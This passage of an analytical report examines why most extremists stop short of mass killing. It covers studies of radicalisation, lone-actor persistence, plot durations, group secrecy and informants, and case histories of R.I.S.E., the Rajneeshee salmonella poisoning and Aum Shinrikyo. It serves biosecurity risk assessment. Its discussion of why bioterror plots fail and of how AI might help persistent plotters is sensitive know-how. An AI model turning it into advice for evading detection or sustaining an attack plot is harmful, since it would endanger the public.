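Surprisingly, attackers were less likely to have joined an extremist group: 58 of them had, compared with 86 of the others. Schuurman and Carthy suggest that most groups in Western countries know a terrorist campaign would end in prison or death, so they teach their members to stay roughly within the law. Groups may also turn away people who seem erratic, and many members have jobs and families to lose. *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence*, a summary of the project by Leiden Security and Global Affairs, says that many extremists will not take personal risks for their cause. Earlier studies had linked group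 membership with more violence, but they also counted acts meant only to injure, such as hate crimes. Both findings could be right if groups tolerate beatings but discourage terrorist attacks. Membership does not make an attack less likely when the group believes only in violence.

Neither the interviews nor this comparison separates extremists who tried to kill a few people from those who tried to kill many. Almost half of the crimes in the American plot data were mass-casualty plots, so people who get as far as plotting are often willing to hurt several people. This suggests that, when the threshold for mass casualties is low, the important difference arises before people start plotting. The evidence on why extremists refrain from killing thousands is separate, and consists largely of arguments about what different attackers have to lose.

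### Supporters to keep, and people who want everyone dead

A group that needs recruits, money, shelter or votes has to consider how its supporters will react to an attack. Too many deaths, or the wrong victims, may drive them away and provoke a response that destroys the group. Jake's and Ben's organisations reasoned this way. A contagious disease would make the problem much worse because nobody can confine it to the enemy. It could kill the group's supporters, its members and their families, and reach the countries that shelter them. This added danger is limited to a narrow class of weapons, which excludes chemical weapons and non-contagious agents such as anthrax.

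Having supporters does not prevent a group from massacring outsiders. Hamas had a large following when it led the October 2023 attack, which killed more than 1,100 people in Israel. Supporters restrain a group most when they care about the victims or expect to suffer from the retaliation.

Some people have no supporters to alienate, and someone who hates humanity or believes the world must end before a better one can begin would not be put off by a disease that spreads out of control. *Who would destroy the world?*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2016), asked who would cause a global catastrophe if they had the means, and pointed out that researchers on human extinction had paid little attention to the question. Two 2018 papers by Torres catalogued the kinds of people and groups that might cause one deliberately or by accident. According to *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective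 Altruism Forum, these papers called for more concern about people with "omnicidal" beliefs (a wish to kill everyone) as powerful technologies become easier to obtain. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) added more historical examples.

Apocalyptic belief can remove moral and strategic objections together. The former white supremacists thought killing might be right in a holy war or if God commanded it. Isolation also removes several barriers, because a person outside any group has no leader to forbid an attack and usually fewer people to look after. In Schuurman and Carthy's sample, 28 of 102 attackers had become more isolated as they radicalised, compared with 10 of 102 others. But an isolated person may still be held back by conscience, a drug habit or a short attention span, and even someone without these barriers may have no reason to kill everyone.

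Very few known groups or individuals have seriously tried to kill on this scale. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, which expected an apocalypse. Attempts could be rare because nearly all other extremists hold back to keep their supporters and protect themselves, or because the skills are too hard to acquire. A man who wanted to kill everyone but had only a rifle would be recorded as an ordinary mass shooter. It is therefore unclear from the small number of attempts how much of the restraint is by choice.

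Torres's examples show that some people wish to kill everyone, but people voice many violent wishes that they never act on. The philosopher Simon Knutsson objected that a list of people who have expressed such urges also misses anyone who has kept quiet about them. The list could therefore overstate or understate the number of dangerous people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that well under one in a million of the people able to make an epidemic virus would try to do so in a given year, but this is largely a judgement because there are so few cases to count. If many people could make such a virus, even a share that small might matter, because a single success could kill millions.

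### Attention and belonging

Most terrorists may not be trying to kill as many people as possible. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that if they cared most about the number of deaths, some would surely have become better at killing over the decades. But most attacks kill hardly anyone, even though much deadlier ones have needed little preparation. Schuurman likewise describes terrorism as theatre, in which murder is mainly a way to draw attention to a cause or grievance. He adds that many people who radicalise want to "be someone" more than to "do something".

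The life histories are consistent with this, since Simi's interviewees had often joined for acceptance, protection from bullies or the thrill of belonging to something forbidden. Gwern also thinks that true fanatics are very rare, because most people value ordinary comforts too much to give up everything for one goal. The men who chose cocaine or their children over the movement are examples of people who would not make that sacrifice.

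However, extremists who hurt few people, or none, may still have wanted to hurt many. Only 9.1% of the American mass-casualty plots achieved their goals, mostly because outsiders stopped the plotters first.

The best objection is that people who want attention may want many victims, because a massacre receives far more coverage than a minor attack. Some extremist groups also see mass killing as a way to recruit and to improve their image. But people seeking attention still have little need to kill thousands, or to use a difficult weapon, when an attack with a gun or a vehicle can make them notorious within days. People who joined a group mainly for company would probably lose their friends even if an attack succeeded, because they would die or go to prison.

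## Lone actors who give up or settle for less

Someone who decides to carry out an attack alone has to keep working until the day of the attack. An ambitious plan can take months, and in that time the planner may get bored or frightened, start a relationship, or fail at some step so often that the plan begins to look hopeless. Members of a group can encourage or shame a wavering member into continuing, but someone acting alone can stop without facing that pressure.

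*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) treats motivation as something a planner has to maintain. The grievance that started a plan may not be what sustains it, and most people lose their drive unless they believe the attack is feasible. A setback therefore delays the plan and can also weaken motivation by making success look less likely. Lone planners may also find it harder than group members to overcome their reluctance to kill.

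Temperament probably adds to the problem. *The Base Rate Study* found that low self-control, thrill-seeking and substance abuse were more common among lone-actor terrorists than in a survey sample of the general population. Schuurman and Carthy had also linked low self-control to involvement in attacks, so the impulsiveness that helps lead someone to violence may also make them bad at long, patient work. But the lone actors were more often unemployed and less often had children, which would have left them more free time.

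### Preparation and leaks

Schuurman and colleagues examined 55 lone actors from Europe and North America. They took 43 from the 119 cases in Gill, Horgan and Deckert's *Bombing Alone* (2014), choosing those with the most information about planning, and added 12 others. About three-quarters of the 55 had carried out an attack, and police had arrested the rest when their preparations were well advanced. The sample includes nobody who gave up, so it cannot show how many people do.

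Even these people usually prepared little. At least 71% had a rudimentary plan, while 11% attacked on the spur of the moment. Although 62% chose firearms, only 35% took firearms training, and 13% looked for extra money. The last two figures could be higher, because the researchers found no information on either training or money in 29% of cases. Someone could prepare this much without being especially persistent.

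Many of the 55 also had encouragement or help from others. About 62% were in contact with other radicals or extremists, 78% drew encouragement from propaganda or violent role models, and 29% had practical help with their preparations. But the decision to attack was nearly always their own, and only two came under outside pressure or guidance. Would-be attackers without such contacts may well give up more often, although this sample cannot show it.

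Lone actors also tend to leak, which means revealing their beliefs or intentions to others, on purpose or by accident. Hamm and Spaaij (2015), in *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, collected 98 American cases from 1940 to 2013. In most of the 83 cases that were not stings, the lone actor had announced or hinted at violence beforehand. For comparison, *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* covers 170 American mass public shooters, whatever their motive.

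| Sample | What other people could have learned beforehand | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 55 lone actors (Schuurman and colleagues) | Extreme convictions | 86% |
| | Suspicious and possibly violent activity | 58% |
| | A wish to commit some unspecified attack | About 33% |
| | A specific plan | 26% |
| 38 American lone actors, 1940–2000 (Hamm and Spaaij) | Violent intent, stated or implied | 84% |
| 45 American lone actors, 2001–2013 (Hamm and Spaaij) | Violent intent, stated or implied | 76% |
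| 170 mass public shooters, 1966–2019 | Any intent to harm | 46.5% |
| | A specific plan for a mass shooting | 21% |

People usually quote the high figures. *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019) also reports that in 86.5% of cases others knew of the person's grievances, extreme ideology and desire to hurt people. But extreme talk seldom leads to an attack, so a relative who hears it learns little about whether one will follow. Specific plans are much more useful to the police, but only about a fifth to a quarter of attackers reveal them. Righetti cites another study of lone actors that also found 21% gave away some details.

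A leak stops a plot only if somebody understands it and acts in time. On the morning of 1 November 2013, a man sent his brother text messages, one of which suggested he was about to kill himself. His father called the local police, who called the police in Los Angeles. Officers reached the man's flat within six minutes of that call, but he had started shooting at Los Angeles airport about 45 minutes earlier.

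Schuurman and colleagues estimate that lone actors begin to reveal their convictions and intentions years before the attack on average, and usually before they start most of their practical preparations. The dates are often rough guesses from press reports. If the order is right, friends and relatives have a long time to talk someone out of attacking.

### How long plots last

How long a plot takes is easier to measure than how determined the planner is. Kaplan (2012) searched court documents and other public records for *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*. He found 35 plots against Americans between September 2001 and June 2011, and could date the beginning of 30. Since a plot rarely has an obvious first day, he gave each one an earliest and a latest plausible start. For example, the men who planned to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey trained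 with firearms in January 2006, and one of them scouted the base that August. The police arrested them in May 2007, so the plot had lasted between nine and 16 months.

In Kaplan's statistical model, plots last 270 days on average, and 95% last between 33 and 750 days. About 3.6 known plots began each year, which, multiplied by the average duration of 0.74 years, gives 2.6 plots in progress at any one time. Kaplan left out plots that fell apart on their own, so the real number must have been higher.

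These durations are a poor measure of perseverance because four in five of the 35 plots ended in arrest, and many of those plotters might have carried on for longer. Kaplan's data also include groups, whose members could encourage one another, and stings, in which an informant may keep a half-hearted suspect interested.

Righetti reports a much longer figure from a 2015 study by Smith and colleagues. American lone actors averaged 1,900 days, more than five years, between their first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. That period includes any time at large after an attack, so it does not measure time spent planning, and a few serial bombers can raise the average a great deal. As Righetti points out, it is also unclear how much the lone actors did during that time.

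### How many would keep going

Righetti's model of the risk that a lone actor will cause an epidemic covers how long people persist. He estimates that, of people who have worked towards an attack for one month, a share of 1/*t*<sup>*k*</sup> would still be working on it after *t* months. His best guess for *k* is 1, which means the share halves each time the duration doubles, leaving a third after three months and a twelfth after a year. His 90% range for *k* is 0.5 to 1.55.

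Righetti drew on several kinds of evidence. The researcher Rose Hadshar estimated from public reports how long 13 CBRN plots and 14 later lone-actor plots had taken. In a survey, 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, estimated what proportion of lone actors would spend a given amount of time on a biological weapon. Righetti also estimated how much effort past lone actors had put into various kinds of preparation. As a check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

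The last row of the table is calculated from Kaplan's model, counting only plots that lasted at least a month.

| Estimate | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's best guess | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| His 90% range | 20–60% | 7–40% | 2–30% | 1–20% |
| 13 CBRN plots | 46% or more | 38% or more | 23% or more | 8% or more |
| 14 lone-actor plots | 67% or more | 33% or more | 7% or more | 7% or more |
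| Specialists (median) | 50% | 20% | 8% | – |
| Superforecasters (median) | 50% | 25% | 8% | – |
| Dieters in a clinical study | 71% | 44% | – | – |
| New Year's resolutions | 65% | 49% | 48% | – |
| Known jihadist plots (Kaplan) | 87% | 62% | 25% | 3% |

None of this is strong evidence. The 7% figure is one plot out of 14. Hadshar's cases often ended because police made an arrest, so Righetti treats those shares as minimums. A plotter who attacked after two months would also count as not having lasted three, even though he hadn't given up. The survey medians are opinions, and Righetti gives the three-month figure as about 35% in one place and 50% in another. His own reading of the lone-actor studies, made before he saw the survey results, agreed closely with them. But the specialists may have relied on the same few studies, which would make the agreement less reassuring.

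Everyday comparisons, such as dieting and keeping resolutions, are even weaker evidence. Righetti expects attackers to give up sooner than dieters because their task is harder, but he acknowledges that they may also be more motivated. People who report on their own resolutions probably exaggerate their success. At most, these comparisons show that it would not be unusual for half or more of the participants to quit within six months.

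The number of planners who persist with a long project depends heavily on the shape of the dropout curve. On Righetti's curve, dropout slows over time. Half of the planners who reach one month drop out by the end of the second, whereas losing half of those who reach one year takes another year. That is plausible if the least committed leave first. If the same proportion dropped out every month instead, again leaving 32% after three months, only about 0.2% would last a year, compared with 8% on Righetti's curve. There is too little evidence about the second year to rule out a curve between the two.

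Kaplan's figures differ most from Righetti's for the start of a plot. By Kaplan's figures, 87% of the known jihadist plots that lasted a month would have lasted three, whereas Righetti puts the share at 32%. One explanation is that most people who give up early never come to anyone's attention. If those early dropouts account for the whole difference, there were about 170 of them for every 100 recorded plots. Adding 170 unrecorded dropouts to the earlier example of 100 American mass-casualty plots would lower the attack rate from 28% to about 10%. Righetti's range for three months would put the rate between 6% and 19%. This is only a rough consistency check, because it combines different kinds of plots and relies on an estimate that is largely judgement. It also leaves out everyone who stopped in the first month, who may be the largest group.

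People who want a biological or chemical weapon may be more persistent than the average lone actor. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* is an exploratory comparison of 33 cases. According to Righetti, it found that the more autonomous lone actors planned for longer and sought more destructive weapons. He also suggests that a trained biologist might keep trying longer than a novice, because success would seem more likely, although his model gives both the same persistence. But someone working on a difficult project can switch to an easier way of killing people at any time, which may be why Righetti's respondents expected so few to last a year.

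For a difficult weapon, the risk comes mainly from the few people who persist. The typical respondent estimated that a science graduate without specialist training had less than a 1% chance of making a virus in three months and a 7% chance in a year, so most of the expected successes came from people who kept at it for at least 12 months. Anything that shortened the work, including AI, could help some people succeed who would otherwise have quit.

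### Settling for less

Many planners who run into difficulty scale down instead of giving up violence. Cato Hemmingby of the Norwegian Police University College looked for signs of this among militant Islamists in Western Europe. His *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality* (2017) compared unlaunched plots with launched attacks from 1994 to 2016. He classed an attack as having a mass-casualty focus if it could have harmed more than about five people.

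| | Well-documented plots | Launched attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at mass casualties | 87.0% | 54.3% |
| Aimed at few casualties | 22.1% | 45.7% |
| Aimed at a well-protected target | 42.7% | 14.3% |

(Some plots had more than one option, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.)

Hemmingby concludes that jihadists are more ambitious early in planning than later, and suggests that groups sometimes scale back grand ideas as they go. No launched attack struck a head of state or a major state building, although several plotters had considered such targets. They may have looked at the security and chosen easier targets.

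But the plots and the attacks are different cases, so the attacks could be less ambitious than the plots even if nobody changed a plan, provided that the police stopped more of the ambitious plots. By Hemmingby's counts, attackers launched 38 of 105 mass-casualty plans (36%) and 32 of 49 limited ones (65%). Big plans usually take longer and involve more people, which increases the chance of discovery. The difference between plots and attacks is probably due partly to scaling down and partly to policing, but these data don't show how much each contributes.

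Lone attackers had smaller aims. Of the 45 attacks by one person, 37.8% aimed for mass casualties, compared with 84.0% of the 25 attacks by several people. Lone attackers most often used blades, while groups used explosives in 20 of their 25 attacks. Only 26 of the 70 attacks killed anyone, and eight of those caused 94% of the deaths. Established networks had a part in seven of those eight. Some lone attackers may never have wanted to carry out a larger attack. Hemmingby notes that people acting alone carried out seven of the eight attacks on a named individual, as one would expect if the motive was a personal grudge or a wish to punish an insult to the Prophet.

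People in Europe who tried and failed to join jihadists abroad, nearly always in Syria, show a clearer change of plan. Between January 2014 and June 2019, 32 of them were involved in 25 known plots at home, a count that misses several cases in Belgium and France. Eight of the plots led to attacks, which killed seven people, five of them in a truck attack in Stockholm, and injured 18. Nine of the 25 plots involved only a knife or another blade. Seven of the 32 people attacked, or had their plots discovered, within three months of the failed journey. One man stabbed three soldiers in Nice five days after Turkish authorities stopped him on his way to Syria.

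These people had wanted to join a war, not commit a massacre, so the knife attacks are only loosely a case of scaling down. The attacks do show how quickly someone can turn to whatever is at hand when the preferred course is closed. Not everyone chose a simple method. After two failed attempts to reach Syria in 2017, a man in Cologne allegedly produced the poison ricin before the police arrested him. In about half of the plots, someone had been in contact with Islamic State, usually online, so many of these people had encouragement that an isolated planner would lack.

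One of the French cases is a rare record of an abandoned plot. After the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, Djebril Amara began to plan an attack on a military base in the south of France. He had two associates he had met online. One said he was willing but showed little enthusiasm, and Amara said he had shelved the idea by March. The police arrested the three men four months later, and a court sentenced each to nine years in prison for criminal conspiracy. Amara had an obvious reason to say he had already stopped. If he was telling the truth, his associate's lack of enthusiasm ended the plot within about two months, and anyone counting foiled plots could easily credit the police with stopping it.

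### Unconventional weapons

Ackerman and Pinson (2014) similarly conclude in *An Army of One* that lone actors and small independent cells largely fit their CBRN ambitions to their capabilities. In START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, Pinson writes that such people "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". They also tend to have narrower and more personal motives than larger organisations, and their CBRN activities attract better media coverage. A modest plot with a frightening substance may therefore give a lone actor much of the attention he wants.

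People who seek CBRN weapons often fail to get them. Righetti cites a database in which 21 of 82 individuals (26%) who sought one obtained it. For all other attempts, mostly by groups, the figure works out to 242 of 499 (48%). Both rates are probably too high because many failures go unrecorded.

Some lone actors' ambitions may match their capabilities because they want only what they can manage, in which case greater capability would change little. Others may have wanted much more and scaled back their plans, and they would aim higher if they could. Schuurman and colleagues see some evidence for this second group. Many of their 55 lone actors seem to have gathered weapons before giving the attack much thought, and may have fitted their intentions to their means. Ackerman and Pinson raise the possibility that new technologies will produce more harmful lone actors.

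### The ones who kept going

Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, after preparing alone for a long time. The think tank Chatham House (2016) calls his attack a "black-swan event" with very high odds against it, and warns against treating him as typical of lone actors. While preparing, he travelled to Prague to buy weapons from criminals but came back without any. That setback could have ended another man's plan, but Breivik was unusually organised and disciplined.

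Anders Breivik told the court in 2012 that he had first planned to set off three bombs in Oslo. Making one was much harder than he had expected, so he settled for a single bomb followed by a shooting. The bomb killed eight people and the shooting killed 69. A planner who gives up a difficult weapon for a simpler one therefore does not necessarily become less dangerous.

Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", persisted for much longer. Hamm and Spaaij attribute 16 bombings over 17 years to him, which killed three people. George Metesky, another of their cases, planted bombs in New York between 1940 and 1956 and killed nobody. Such persistence was not especially rare, since about 40% of the 38 American lone actors active before 2001 attacked more than once. But these men carried out a series of small attacks, each of which brought a result and some publicity. That is easier to keep up than years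 of work on one weapon with nothing to show for it, which the most destructive plans would require of someone working alone.

Schuurman and colleagues describe Breivik and Kaczynski as exceptions who avoided leaking their secrets, and they warn that the most dangerous lone actors may be the hardest to find. Hamm and Spaaij, however, count Kaczynski among those who broadcast their intent. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a leak. Kaczynski told nobody around him what he was doing, but in 1995 he got newspapers to publish his manifesto. His brother recognised the writing, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in 1996.

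## How groups fail: recruitment, secrecy and internal conflict

A group gives a plotter the extra labor, money, skills and mutual encouragement that Kaczynski did without. But any member might inform, quit or try to take over, and the group has to spend part of its effort preventing that.

### Control and secrecy

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *The terrorist's dilemma* that leaders have to trade control over their members against secrecy. He draws on agency theory, a branch of economics that studies what happens when one person relies on another whose work he cannot fully observe. Terrorist leaders have to delegate, which causes trouble when their members have different aims. Some members want to keep part of the money, and others want more violence than the leaders think will help the cause. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro 2013) adds that these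 groups look for recruits who are predisposed to violence, and that such people are rarely good at following instructions.

Terrorist leaders find it harder than ordinary employers to check people's work and dismiss those who do it badly. Operatives work out of sight, and an attack may fail because of laziness or bad luck. Replacements are scarce, and looking for them is risky. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, argue that leaders therefore need a record of what each person has done, so that they can tell repeated bad luck from habitual shirking. Because leaders often die or go to prison, the record has to be kept on paper or in other members' memories. Police can then seize the papers or question those members.

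In their mathematical model, groups also have a reason to keep using unreliable people. A leader with few operatives would like to send the best one every time, but an operative who knows he will be chosen regardless has less reason to try hard. The leader can threaten to pass him over after a failure, which works only if both remember his record. Since some failures are bad luck, the leader will sometimes have to carry out the threat and send somebody worse.

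Written records can expose a group to the police, as happened to ETA, the Basque separatist group. On 5 November 1986 French police seized a large cache of its documents at a chair factory. The papers described ETA's internal organisation, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. Even after those raids, one of ETA's top leaders was carrying a chart of the group's structure when French police caught him in 1987.

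To find out how common such problems are, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of violent underground groups active since 1880. Fifty-seven describe serious conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did. Some were about money. A small West German group, the Movement of the 2nd of June, robbed several banks in 1975 and then split over how to spend the proceeds. Only 25 of the memoirs mention record-keeping that made the group less secure. The true share is probably higher, because few people writing about their lives as terrorists want to dwell on bookkeeping. But the low count could also mean that many groups kept few written records.

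Some groups may escape the trade-off between security and control. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA reorganised its military operations into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. It became more secure without losing much control. Marone (2014), in a review of Shapiro's book, asks whether the trade-off is less rigid than Shapiro claims. Shapiro answers that the IRA had introduced new ways of organising, and that such innovations seem rare in terrorism.

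Leaders can also accept less control over their members. David Ervine, once a bomb maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that in the late 1980s its leaders left "very heinous and counterproductive activities" unpunished because they needed members' support. Ervine had reasons to present the leadership as moderate, but if he was right, weak control can make a group more violent than its leaders want.

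Shapiro's findings may apply less to some groups planning mass killings, because his evidence comes mainly from organisations that fought for years, with members to pay and territory or supporters to consider. Four friends planning one shooting do not have to pay anyone, and a group that does not care who dies has less need to supervise its choice of victims. The findings are more relevant to a long weapons project, which involves money, specialists and work that non-specialists cannot easily judge. A leader without scientific training may be unable to tell whether a specialist has failed because the task is hard or because he has stopped trying. Shapiro and Siegel list Aum Shinrikyo among the groups whose paperwork, apart from its subject, could have come from any ordinary organisation.

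### Old friends and new recruits

Most American plotters in recent years took no orders from such an organisation. In PIRUS-Plots, people acting alone or in cliques were responsible for nearly 98% of violent plots and attacks from 2011 to 2021. A clique is a small set of associates, typically two to four people, who offend together without ties to any wider network or organised group.

Belonging to a clique seems to help people move from talk to action. Jensen and colleagues compared people who mobilised to violence with people who only made threats, and reported that those who had radicalised in a clique were 5.5 times as likely to mobilise. Isolation may explain this, since clique members hear few opposing views and may try to outdo one another.

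The 5.5 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Of the 957 people in this comparison, 86% had mobilised, so nobody could have been 5.5 times as likely as average to do so. If 80% of similar people outside cliques mobilised, their odds would be 4 to 1. The odds for clique members would be 5.5 times that, or 22 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%. Very few extremists in general mobilise, so among them the same ratio would mean nearly 5.5 times the risk. This assumes that the people charged with making threats are typical of those who never act. They may not be, because threatening someone is easy to do alone, and a clique that only talks may never come to a prosecutor's attention. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from roughly 2 to 14.

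Schuurman and Carthy's finding that attackers were less likely to have joined an extremist group appears to contradict this. Both results can be right if formal organisations restrain their members and cliques do not. PIRUS-Plots gives some support to this explanation. Among people who mobilised, the odds of being involved in a mass-casualty plot rather than a smaller violent one were 1.9 times as high for clique members, and 2.4 times as high for lone offenders, as for everyone else. Most of the people in that comparison group presumably belonged to a larger group.

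Once a violent plot is under way, it seems more likely to succeed if the plotters know other extremists, and less likely if they try to recruit for it. Jensen and colleagues measured what they call "denser network connections" by counting the other criminal extremists each plotter knew. Each additional contact raised the odds of somebody using a weapon by 26%, while trying to recruit people for the plot lowered those odds by 82%.

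Existing contacts and new recruits probably carry different risks. A plotter who already knows several committed extremists can draw on their skills and has some idea whom to trust, while one who has to look for help must tell people about the plot before knowing how they will react, and one of them may be an informant. Group members alerted the authorities in only 4.3% of foiled mass-casualty plots, far fewer than informants and undercover agents did. Many of those plots had only one member, so the 4.3% understates the risk of betrayal within a group. If 40% of the plots involved more than one person, a member alerted the authorities in about 11% of those group plots.

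But informants cannot be the whole explanation. Jensen and colleagues' model controls for informants and bystander reports, and recruiting is still linked to 82% lower odds. Without those controls, the figure was 84%. Perhaps people recruit because they lack something the attack requires, which would make recruiting a sign of a weak plot. Recruiting may also be better documented in failed plots, because prosecutors in conspiracy cases have good reason to record every attempt to bring someone in, while nobody may ever learn whom a successful attacker approached.

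When Jensen and colleagues used the stricter definition of success, whether plotters achieved their goals, having contacts no longer made a statistically significant difference, and neither did recruiting. Acting alone made no detectable difference under either definition. An earlier study that they cite, of 88 far-right incidents in the United States, found that successful attacks tended to involve lone actors. These data come mostly from plots with guns and bombs, which one person can often manage, so they provide little evidence on whether a group has an advantage with a weapon that nobody could make alone.

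### The risk each member adds

The risk of exposure grows with the size of the group. If each of *n* members independently has a 5% chance (an illustrative figure) of giving the plot away, by informing, talking carelessly or attracting the police, the chance that none of them does is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

| People in the plot | Chance that nobody gives it away | The same, if the plot lasts twice as long | Advantage needed over a lone plotter |
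|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | – |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 77% | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 60% | 36% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 36% | 13% | 2.6 times |

For the extra members to be worth the risk, a group that remains undiscovered must be more likely to succeed than a lone plotter. The last column shows how many times as likely, using the shorter plot. A group of five needs to be only 1.2 times as likely to succeed, but a group of twenty needs to be 2.6 times as likely, which is impossible if a lone attacker with a gun would succeed half the time. For a weapon that needs several kinds of expertise, a lone plotter's chance may be close to zero, so even a large group could be worthwhile. This is one reason to expect large conspiracies mainly with such weapons, which are also the ones for which an AI that could replace an accomplice would matter most.

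A difficult weapon often requires a longer plot, so the third column shows the results if members face the same 5% risk again in the second half.

The weakest assumption is that members' risks of giving the group away are independent. Members of one group usually resemble one another and respond to the same events. Suppose half of all groups consist of close friends who would never give each other away, and in the other half each member has a 10% chance of doing so. The average risk is still 5%, but the chance that a group of twenty stays secret rises from 36% to 56%. Groups of siblings or old friends may therefore stay secret much more often than the table suggests. Doubt can also spread if one member's arrest or loss of nerve frightens the others into talking. The group may then lose several people at once, although losing the first would have been enough to end its secrecy.

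Size can also raise the risk per person. Five members form 10 pairs who might exchange messages or quarrel, while twenty form 190. Leaders can divide the group into cells so that an informer can reveal only part of the plan, but people who know less are harder to coordinate, which is Shapiro's problem again.

The table also leaves out people who refuse to join. If half the people a founder approaches refuse, finding four recruits means telling eight people, so nine know of the plan, including the founder. If those who refused are as likely to talk as those who joined, the chance that the plan stays secret falls from 77% to 63%. Those who refused are probably more likely to talk, since they have less to lose.

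### Two small groups

Some groups that plotted biological attacks broke up because of internal conflict. For the working paper *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, last revised in 2001), W. Seth Carus of the National Defense University searched public sources for every twentieth-century case in which someone used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent. He lists 54 alleged terrorist cases, of which he could substantiate 27, and concludes that some of the people involved wanted mass casualties but lacked the capability. In a small group, members may also end a plot before anyone learns what it could have done.

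R.I.S.E. was one such group. Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, two college students in Chicago, started it around the end of 1971. They wanted to use disease to kill most of humanity and leave a chosen few to repopulate the planet. The plan required survivors, so the two had to tell other people about it. The journalist Brendan Koerner writes that Schwandner reportedly envisioned eight couples, sixteen members in all. With the same 5% risk per person, sixteen people would have had a 44% chance of keeping the secret, and a lower chance if anyone who refused to join also knew about the plan.

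Schwandner and Pera had already narrowed their target from all of humanity to the region around Chicago when people they had tried to involve went to the authorities. Police arrested the pair in January 1972. They later fled to Cuba, where they went to prison. Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light punishment, but Schwandner seems to have died in Cuba.

The founders of R.I.S.E. were teenagers with an enormous aim and few resources, and they might well have failed even if nobody had informed on them. Still, the case shows clearly why recruiting is dangerous when hardly anyone shares the group's aim. A man who proposes to kill nearly everybody is asking his listener to accept the deaths of family and friends, so he is likely to have more trouble finding an accomplice than a man who wants to rob a bank.

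The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, were much better organised. They had built a commune in rural Oregon in the early 1980s and were in conflict with their neighbours and the county government. In 1984 a small circle around Ma Anand Sheela, who ran the commune, planned to make local people ill so that fewer would vote in the November county election. As a trial, members contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, the county seat, with bacteria that cause food poisoning. The contamination made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

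The Rajneeshees' poisoning was a mass-casualty attack by any definition that counts a few hundred injuries, but its aim was not mass killing. The group wanted to win an election and go on living in Oregon. It had also brought in homeless people from elsewhere to vote with its members, but county officials blocked that effort by tightening voter registration. With little hope of winning, the group gave up on the election. It did not repeat the poisoning because doing so no longer served a purpose, even though the trial had worked and the police had not discovered the plan.

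The Rajneeshees kept their role in the poisoning in The Dalles secret for about a year, until a quarrel among their leaders exposed it. Carus observes that nearly all bioterrorists try to hide the use of a biological agent, often because success depends on people taking the outbreak for a natural one. Public health investigators in Oregon at first reached the wrong conclusion about the cause of the outbreak. But a group that relies on this deception has to keep its members quiet after the attack as well as before, and the Rajneeshees could not. In September 1985 Sheela and several associates left for Europe after falling out with other leaders, and Rajneesh publicly accused them of the poisoning and other crimes. Investigators then searched the commune, and former insiders testified. Sheela and the commune's nurse, Ma Anand Puja, went to prison.

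## Aum Shinrikyo: money, scientists and repeated failure

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world, whereas the Rajneeshees had poisoned people to win a county election. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the sect's biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside governments. Despite its money, land, obedient workers and science graduates, Aum is not known to have hurt anyone with its biological attacks, although its nerve agent killed about 20 people.

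Much of the evidence on Aum's inner workings comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team held 25 interviews with past and present members between 2008 and 2012, many of them with men on death row. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, and the authorities did not allow recordings. Twenty of the interviews were with two men, the chemist Masami Tsuchiya and the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, never spoke to the team. The account of why his programme failed therefore comes largely from colleagues, some of whom had competed with him for Aum's resources.

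Other stories about Aum are even less reliable. Australian police concluded that members had tested nerve agent on sheep at a remote ranch in 1993, but Nakagawa dismissed this as an internet rumour, and a chemist who reviewed the evidence for Danzig and colleagues found it unconvincing. Arms Control Wonk's *Death Cult Drones, Maybe* warns that a claim about Aum can have many citations that trace back to very few real sources.

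### From yoga school to murder

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. In 1985 he began to say he had a mission to save the world from a coming catastrophe. His group had 1,300 members in July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. The number of renunciates, who gave up their families and possessions to live in its communes, grew from three at the end of 1986 to 390 at the end of 1989. Asahara had said it would take 30,000 renunciates to prevent Armageddon. As the number stayed far below that, he began to teach that only Aum's members would survive, and later that Aum should bring about the catastrophe.

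Aum began killing before it started its weapons programmes. In September 1988 a member accidentally drowned during religious training. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, so its leaders secretly burned the body. A few months later a friend of the dead man decided to leave, and five senior members strangled him on Asahara's orders. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of Aum followers, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Asahara taught that an enlightened person could kill someone to secure the victim a better rebirth.

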